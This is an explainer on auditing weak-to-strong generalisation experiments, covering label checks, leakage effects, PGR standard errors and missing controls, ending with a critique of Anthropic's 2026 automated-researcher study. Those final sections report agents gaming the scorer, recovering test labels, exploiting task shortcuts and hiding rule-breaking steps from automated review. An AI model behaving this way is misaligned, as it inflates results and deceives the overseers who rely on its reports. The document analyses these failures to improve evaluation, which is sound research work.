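1. **Measure the accuracy of the stored labels.** Look up each text's true answer in the original dataset, and compare the result with the teacher's test accuracy. A lower value suggests misplaced or swapped labels. A higher one suggests a leak, related items or a teacher that labelled its own training data.
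2. **Run the two scoring tests.** The teacher's predictions should give a PGR of 0 and the ceiling model's predictions a PGR of 1. A clearly different value points to the scoring code.
3. **Run the identity check.** If the labels and the scoring are correct but the student is far from 70%, the fault probably lies in how the pipeline loads the labels or trains the student.
4. **Run the ceiling check through the label file.** If this ceiling is low but an ordinary ceiling run is normal, the problem is in the loading code. If both are low, the training settings or the prompt are more likely.

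For example, suppose an identity student scores 50%. The stored labels are 70% accurate and both scoring tests pass, so the teacher, the label file and the scoring code are probably fine. The ceiling is 50% when the labels go through the label file and 90% when they come straight from the dataset. The code must therefore be pairing labels with the wrong examples after it loads them, and printing ten examples with their labels just before training should show the mismatch.

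A researcher can also test the checks by adding a fault on purpose. Overwriting 20% of the weak labels with true ones should raise label accuracy from 70% to 76%. If the measured value doesn't change, the check is probably reading the wrong file or field.

### Which leaks raise scores most

The best measurements of different leaks come from tabular data, where each example is a row of numbers or categories. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) added leaks to otherwise correct experiments on up to 2,047 datasets. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared clean and leaky runs 600 times across eight datasets. The table gives the average increase in AUC, in hundredths.

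| Leak | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +4.5 | – |
| Choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score | +4.0 | – |
| Replacing categories with average labels that include test labels | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Using test labels to choose input features | +0.1 to +1.8 | +1.9 |
| Copying test rows into the training data | +1.3 to +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Splitting related rows between training and test data | +1.0 (one dataset) | – |
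| Using test data to decide when to stop training | +0.8 | – |
| Using test rows, without labels, to rescale features | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In both studies, leaks that involve test labels, test scores or whole test rows matter much more than rescaling, which uses only the test inputs. The exact order is less certain. In a second experiment by Roth, picking the best of ten seeds added only 1.6 points for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed. The 4.0 points for choosing a configuration are measured against a random choice, so they include some real improvement from picking a better model.

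The size of a leak also depends on how much each true label contributes to the leaked feature. Sharma added a meaningless category to the data and replaced each category value with the average label of its rows, including test rows. AUC rose by 5.9 points with about two rows per category, because each row's own label made up roughly half of its average, and by 0.6 points with fifty rows per category.

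Models that can memorise individual examples gain more from copied test rows. In Sharma's experiments, copying 20% of the test rows raised AUC by 2.6 points for random forests and 0.7 for logistic regression. Roth expects neural networks without regularisation to gain at least as much as random forests when there are enough copies, but neither study tested neural networks. These gains come from copies with true labels, whereas a weak-to-strong student's copies carry the teacher's labels, so the tabular results can't predict whether PGR would rise or fall.

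Using test labels to decide when to stop training may matter more for weak-to-strong students than the tabular results suggest. Burns and colleagues found that it raised PGR by 15 percentage points on language tasks, compared with the model at the end of training, and by about 5 on reward modelling. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, 15 percentage points of PGR is three points of accuracy. That isn't directly comparable with Roth's 0.8 points of AUC, but the effect could plausibly be larger because a weak-to-strong student gets worse as it learns its teacher's errors, so stopping at the right moment helps it more.

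### Faults that both main checks miss

Identity and ceiling checks compare models on the same data, so they can't reveal that the data is a poor test of the task. If all three models can use a shortcut such as answer length, the identity student still matches its teacher and the ceiling check still passes. The shortcut baseline is meant to find such problems.

Both checks also miss selection on the test set, because neither repeats the choice between runs. If a researcher tries twenty methods and reports the one with the best test score, that score will tend to be too high even if every run is free of errors.

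Errors in the dataset's own answers are harder to reason about, because their effect depends on the kind of error. Suppose a random share m of the test answers is wrong. A model with real accuracy a gets credit when it is right and the answer is right, or when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

a(1 − m) + (1 − a)m = (1 − 2m)a + m

If a random 5% of the test answers are wrong (m = 5%), the teacher's score falls from 70% to 68%, the student's from 78% to 75.2% and the ceiling model's from 90% to 86%. PGR is 7.2/18, which is still 0.40. Random errors in the test answers lower every score but don't change PGR, apart from adding noise.

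Consistent labelling errors don't cancel out. Suppose the people who labelled the dataset misunderstood one kind of question, which makes up 5% of the training and test data. The teacher and the ceiling model learn the wrong answers from their training labels. In the most extreme case, the student answers all of these questions correctly despite its teacher's labels. On the other 95%, the teacher, student and ceiling model score 70%, 78% and 90%, as before.

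| | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored with the dataset's answers | 71.5 | 74.1 | 90.5 | 0.14 |
| Scored with corrected answers | 66.5 | 79.1 | 85.5 | 0.66 |

Scoring the student against the dataset's answers hides most of its success. An identity run would show no difference, because the new copy would learn the same wrong answers from its teacher. A ceiling of 90.5% would also look fine.

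The only way to find these errors is to check the answers themselves. Reading the items where the student confidently disagrees with the dataset quickly finds some of them, but correcting only those items would favour the student, because errors it shares with the dataset would remain. A fairer estimate comes from checking a random sample of test items without seeing any model's predictions, then recalculating all three scores on that sample.

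## Deciding how much of a reported gain to believe

Suppose an experiment has passed its checks. On 2,000 test items, the teacher scores 70%, the student 76% and the ceiling model 82%, so PGR is 0.50. With 2,000 other items, the result would be slightly different. A researcher should work out how large that difference could be before interpreting the 0.50.

### The standard error of PGR

Call the three scores t, s and c, the gap between teacher and ceiling G = c − t, and the PGR P. The partial derivatives of P give the effect of a small error in each score:

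- ∂P/∂s = 1/G
- ∂P/∂c = −P/G
- ∂P/∂t = −(1 − P)/G

In the example, G is 12 points, so a one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 0.083. The same error in either of the other scores changes it by half as much.

If the errors in the three scores are independent, their variances add up:

SE(P) = √(σ_s² + P²σ_c² + (1 − P)²σ_t²) / G

The standard error of an accuracy a on n items is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 1.02 points for the teacher, 0.95 for the student and 0.86 for the ceiling model. The top of the fraction is then 1.17 points, and dividing by 12 gives a standard error of about 0.10 for PGR. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.31 to 0.69.

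The table shows what happens when the gap shrinks and everything else stays the same.

| Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gap | PGR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 76 | 82 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 70 | 73 | 76 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 70 | 71 | 72 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

With a 2-point gap, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 1.7, which leaves PGR almost entirely uncertain. Even that interval is unreliable, because the formula only works when errors are small compared with the gap. Here the gap has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the ceiling could easily have come out below the teacher. The researcher would need about 77,000 test items to bring the standard error of PGR back to 0.10. Choosing a pair of models with a larger gap is usually easier.

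### Comparing the models item by item

The formula above overstates the error if the three models tend to miss the same questions. They all answer the same test questions, so an unusually difficult sample lowers all three scores and changes PGR less than three separate samples would. The researcher can account for this by comparing the models' answers question by question.

Here is one invented set of answers that fits the accuracies of 70%, 76% and 82%:

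| Teacher | Student | Ceiling model | Items | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 1,190 | 0 |
| right | right | wrong | 70 | 0.5 |
| right | wrong | right | 60 | −1 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 80 | −0.5 |
| wrong | right | right | 230 | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 30 | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 160 | −0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 180 | 0 |

*McNemar's test* checks whether the student really beats the teacher, and it uses only the items where exactly one of them is right. The student alone is right on 260 items and the teacher alone on 140. If the two were equally good, these 400 items should split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √400 = 20. The actual difference is 120, or six standard deviations, so chance in the choice of test items is a very poor explanation.

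The last column does the same job for PGR. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and combines the three models' answers to an item using the derivatives from before:

u = s − P·c − (1 − P)·t

The average of u over all items is always 0, and the standard error of PGR is the standard deviation of u divided by G√n. In this example, the standard error is 0.335/(0.12 × 44.7), or about 0.06 instead of 0.10.

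A researcher who prefers not to use formulas can *bootstrap* the result by drawing 2,000 items at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculating PGR, and doing this several thousand times. The three models' answers to an item have to stay together. So do yes-or-no items from the same question, because a model that misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong. Treating them as separate evidence would make the interval too narrow.

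### Using the identity run as a noise floor

None of this accounts for the randomness in training. A standard error calculated from test items applies to one particular set of teacher, student and ceiling models, and training with another seed would produce a different set. Only repeated training runs can show how much the gain varies between seeds.

Roth measured this kind of variation in a study of leaks in tabular data, using a *placebo comparison* between two correct pipelines that differed only in their random seeds. For random forests, the median standard deviation between seeds was 0.0027 in AUC, and in 10.4% of cases a new seed changed which algorithm looked better. Roth therefore treats any change in AUC smaller than 0.003 as possibly due to the seed rather than the leak.

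An identity run can serve the same purpose in a weak-to-strong experiment, but it isn't a pure placebo, because a fresh copy can do consistently better or worse than its teacher. Repeating the run over several seeds gives an average gain and a spread.

Each main experiment has two possible identity runs, one with the weak model in both roles and one with the strong model in both. The weak-model run is the one to subtract, because it uses the same labels as the main run. The table gives invented results for five seeds, in percentage points.

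| Seed | Strong student minus teacher | Fresh weak copy minus teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The strong student gained 6 points, but a fresh copy of the weak model gained 1.5 from the same labels. That leaves 4.5 points to attribute to the student's greater ability, and PGR falls from 0.50 to 4.5/12, or about 0.38. The last column is the strong student's score minus the weak copy's, because the teacher's score cancels out. In the small GPT-2 replication, this difference is 0.003, compared with an apparent gain of 0.005.

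The last column has a standard deviation of 2.15 points across five seeds, so its mean has a standard error of 0.96. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, extending 2.8 standard errors in each direction, from 1.8 to 7.2 points. The gain is probably real, but anyone who quotes a PGR of 0.38 should add that the data are also consistent with values from 0.15 to 0.60.

The real uncertainty may be larger still, because seeds that split the same dataset differently share most of their data. Roth found a severe version of this problem in cross-validation, where a model trains several times on overlapping parts of a dataset. The usual 95% intervals contained the score on separate data only 55% of the time. That figure doesn't carry over to other designs, but it's a good reason not to trust an interval that barely excludes zero.

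Subtracting the identity gain is also right only if whatever helped the weak copy would have helped the strong student by the same amount. But if the weak copy improved because it saw new questions, a strong student that already knew the material might have gained nothing from them. It makes sense to report the gain both with and without the correction. If the weak copy scores below its teacher, subtraction makes the strong student's gain look larger, so a cautious reader will rely on the uncorrected figure.

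### Finding out where the gain comes from

Two students with the same PGR can behave very differently. A researcher can check for this by measuring how often each student agrees with its teacher, separately for items the teacher gets right and items the teacher gets wrong.

Let A_r be the agreement when the teacher is right and A_w the agreement when it is wrong. On a yes-or-no task, a student that disagrees with a wrong teacher must be right, so

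s = t·A_r + (1 − t)(1 − A_w)

In the table of 2,000 items, the teacher is right on 1,400, and the student agrees with it on 1,260 of them, or 90%. The teacher is wrong on 600, and the student agrees on 340 of those and is right on the other 260, or 43.3%. The student's accuracy is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.433 = 0.76, which matches its accuracy in the table. If the two values differ, the code has probably matched the two models' predictions incorrectly.

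Subtracting t from both sides splits the gain into two parts:

s − t = (1 − t)(1 − A_w) − t(1 − A_r)

The first part is the share of items where the student corrected its teacher, and the second is the share where it made a new mistake. The next table compares this student with another of the same accuracy.

| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the teacher is right | 90% | 98% |
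| Agreement when the teacher is wrong | 56.7% | 75.3% |
| Teacher's mistakes corrected | 260 | 148 |
| New mistakes | 140 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |

The first student corrects far more of its teacher's errors than the second, but it also gets 140 questions wrong that the teacher got right. It may have more to gain from a better training method. The second student mostly copies its teacher and makes a few reliable corrections, so it may need an incentive to disagree more often.

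Random disagreement can't produce a gain when the teacher is right more than half the time. If a student disagreed with a 70% accurate teacher on a random 20% of items, it would lose 14 points of accuracy where the teacher was right and gain only 6 where it was wrong. To beat that teacher, a student must disagree more than 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as often when the teacher is wrong as when it is right. The first student disagreed 4.3 times as often.

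When a task has more than two possible answers, the student can disagree with a wrong teacher and still be wrong, so experimenters have to count corrections directly. A chess puzzle, for example, has many wrong moves.

In the invented data, the ceiling model is also right on 230 of the 260 items that the student corrected, which fits the idea that the weak labels drew out knowledge the strong model already had. If the fresh weak copy from the identity run corrects many of the same items, greater ability isn't needed to explain those corrections. If most of the corrected items come from one data source or have unusually long answers, the student may have found a shortcut.

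Burns and colleagues saved their teachers' predictions on the test set to measure how often the students agreed with them. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students must have copied some mistakes. This was true for the language tasks, chess and reward modelling, at every model size. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on items where the teacher was wrong. In a few of the cases where this loss worked best, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with its teacher.

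Larger students also agreed with their teachers less than smaller students did. The trend was strongest where the teacher was wrong, even in runs without early stopping. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to copy whatever it trains on. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with the limited data used in fine-tuning.

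Readers can compare a new result with the pattern in the 2023 experiments. If a large student trained with plain fine-tuning has a high PGR but agrees with its teacher's mistakes as often as a small student does, the gain must come from unusually few new mistakes. That is possible, but it differs from the 2023 pattern, so the labels would be worth rechecking.

### Looking for true labels in the selection process

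A student trained only on weak labels can still benefit from true labels if the researcher uses them to choose between versions of the student. For example, when Burns and colleagues used true labels to decide when to stop training, PGR was 10 to 15 points higher on the language tasks.

How much a method gains from using true labels to decide when to stop training depends on the method. For the largest gaps between teacher and student, Burns and colleagues found that stopping on true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 points with plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss, which already reduced overfitting to the teacher's errors. Leaking true labels in this way can therefore change which method looks best as well as how good the best one looks. In reward modelling, stopping on true labels and extra training on the conversations together raised PGR from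 roughly 10% with plain fine-tuning to about 30–40%.

Some of the benefit of picking the best accuracy during training is luck. Burns and colleagues note that their best accuracies may be slightly too high because the measurements are noisy.

The same thing happens when a researcher chooses between methods. In the example with 2,000 test items, the student's score has a standard error of 0.95 points, or 0.08 in PGR. Suppose twenty methods all have a true PGR of 0.50 and their errors are independent. The highest of twenty normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score would typically be about 0.65. In practice the methods share test items, and often a teacher, so their errors are partly correlated and the inflation should be smaller.

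Trying more versions inflates the reported gain further, but slowly. In Roth's experiments with random forests, reporting the best seed instead of the average added 0.012 to AUC with 5 seeds and 0.026 with 100. In a separate experiment, the inflation from reporting the best of ten seeds fell from 0.056 at 1,000 rows to 0.005 at 10,000, although the larger size included only the larger datasets.

Besides early stopping, a researcher may use true labels to set the learning rate, choose a filtering threshold or decide which datasets to report. The reader should check which data guided each choice. If a validation set with weak labels guided all of them, the test score is uncontaminated. If the test set guided any of them, the best remedy is to finalize the choices, then score the student once on unused data.

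Burns and colleagues scored their students against true labels many times while they developed their methods. To limit the resulting bias, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. GPT-4's results on those tasks are therefore better evidence than results from the models and tasks that guided development.

### Applying the checks to Anthropic's 2026 study

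The PGR of 0.97 that Wen and colleagues reported in April 2026 is a good test for these steps because it is much higher than earlier results. The team used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that can write code and run experiments, to search for training methods that raised PGR. Each copy worked in its own environment and shared findings and code with the others.

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the teacher did better than chance, the gap between the models was large, and each training run took less than two hours. They built three yes-or-no tasks: choosing the better of two chatbot answers, checking maths solutions and checking code. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another that came from a different source or had harder questions.

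Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task: training on all the weak labels, training only on confident ones, an unsupervised method, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The nine copies worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

Sampling error in a reasonably sized test can't explain a jump from 0.23 to 0.97. The study's text doesn't give the three accuracies behind the 0.97 or the number of test items, which a reader would need to calculate the standard error. But even an error of 0.10 would leave most of the difference.

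#### What the agents could learn from the scorer

Selection is a more serious concern. Wen and colleagues removed the true labels from the agents' environments, but the agents could send predictions to a separate scorer as often as they liked and get back a PGR each time. The team acknowledges that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the best result of a long search guided by true labels, and the same method would probably score lower on new data from the same sources.

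In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the model with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Each round leaked a little information from the true labels into training. Agents also recovered some of the test labels from the scorer.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed this behaviour only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With more practical limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still behaved the same way.

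On maths and coding, the agents also found ways around the task. They used the most frequent answer to a maths problem, and they grouped coding solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were usually correct. They also ran the code against tests they had written, which gave them the answers without the teacher or the student. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The second test set didn't reveal them either, because methods that relied on patterns in the data scored well there too.

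Anthropic's own summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the team detected and disqualified such entries. The team also ran the main search on the chat task because it was harder to game. Both make the 0.97 more credible, but neither removes the effect of choosing the best of many scored attempts.

#### The missing controls

The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail has a PGR of 0.93. It first searches the student's internal activations, without using any labels, for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones. The teacher's labels then determine which end of that direction means "better". The student trains mainly on examples where the direction and the teacher agree. The method then tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make the student's predictions more confident, and more consistent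 when the two answers swap places.

Finally, the method combines 16 students trained with different seeds. Each student judges every pair of answers in both orders, and the method averages the results after discarding the most extreme ones.

Wen and colleagues don't report doing the same for the ceiling, which they describe as the student model trained on true labels. An average of several models often beats a single one, whatever labels they trained on, so a matched ceiling would need 16 models too. With invented scores of 60 for the teacher, 78.6 for the combined students and 80 for a single ceiling model, PGR is 18.6/20, or 0.93. If 16 ceiling models together scored 82, PGR would be 18.6/22, or 0.85. The real effect could be smaller or larger.

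The study also reports no identity run. Using Qwen1.5-0.5B as both supervisor and student would show how much this method gains from averaging and consistency alone. That matters more here than with plain fine-tuning, because many of the method's steps could improve a model even if the student were no stronger than its supervisor.

A shuffled-label control might be even more informative, and we can predict its outcome from the published outline of the method. Shuffling the labels makes it random which end of the direction means "better". The student still trains mainly on examples where label and direction agree, so it still learns the direction. It might therefore score far above 50% after one shuffle and far below 50% after the next. In that case, the teacher would mainly determine which end means "better", and most of the remaining information would come from the student itself.

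That would still count as a solution to the problem as Wen and colleagues define it, since they explicitly allow methods that draw on the student's own knowledge. But it would change what the result means, because the method would need a student whose activations already contain a direction that separates good answers from bad ones, and it might fail on a task where the student has no such direction.

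#### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

The strongest evidence for the agents' methods comes from tasks the agents hadn't searched on. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and applied them to maths and coding without changing their components. According to Anthropic, the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the best human-tuned result. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding.

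A method developed on chat answers can't have been built around the frequency of maths answers or the results of running code, so those shortcuts are unlikely to explain its results. Selection could still have played some part, because the team allowed the methods' settings to be tuned on the new tasks and doesn't state which scores guided the tuning. The ceiling problem also remains if the students worked as a group and the ceiling model didn't. Even so, these results make it hard to dismiss the best method as a product of repeated scoring on one test set. But its drop to 0.47 on coding suggests that 0.97 is a poor guide to how well the method would do on a new task.

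The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using data about which chatbot answers people found helpful. The method improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder treated this as the main caveat in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, under a headline describing the results as having vanished in production.

That reading goes a little too far. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder repeats this, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples and corrects the labels using the student's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The team measured them in only one way, by asking the model to choose A or B with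 a single token, and suspects a better way of asking might help.

A gain within the noise could also be a small real improvement. The production test shows that this method didn't transfer easily to a larger model and different data, but not whether the highest-scoring method would have done better.

#### Remedies and later work

Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents work on several tasks and datasets during the search, then testing the resulting methods on new ones. The new data should come from a different task because, as their maths and coding results show, a harder test set for the same task can contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Anthropic adds that automated research needs evaluations the agents can't tamper with, and that people should inspect the methods as well as the scores.

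Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, raise a broader objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They cite the study as an example of agents optimising a measure of alignment, and point out that people still have to judge whether a higher score reflects a real improvement. When researchers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. The paper doesn't test the weak-to-strong results, but the objection fits them well, because the researchers didn't foresee the agents' tricks and caught only those they could recognise.

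Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), addressed a different problem. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery. The tests of transfer were more demanding than before. Anthropic reports that the best methods also worked on benchmarks withheld from the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search.

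In that study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents could test their methods and revise them after seeing a score, whereas each of the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop a single idea, and this may explain part of the difference. Some agents also hid steps that broke the rules, such as using benchmark data, to get their methods past an automated review.

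The follow-up can't supply the missing controls because it doesn't repeat the weak-to-strong experiment. Anthropic has released the code and datasets for the April study, so another group could add an identity run and a 16-model ceiling without rebuilding the tasks.
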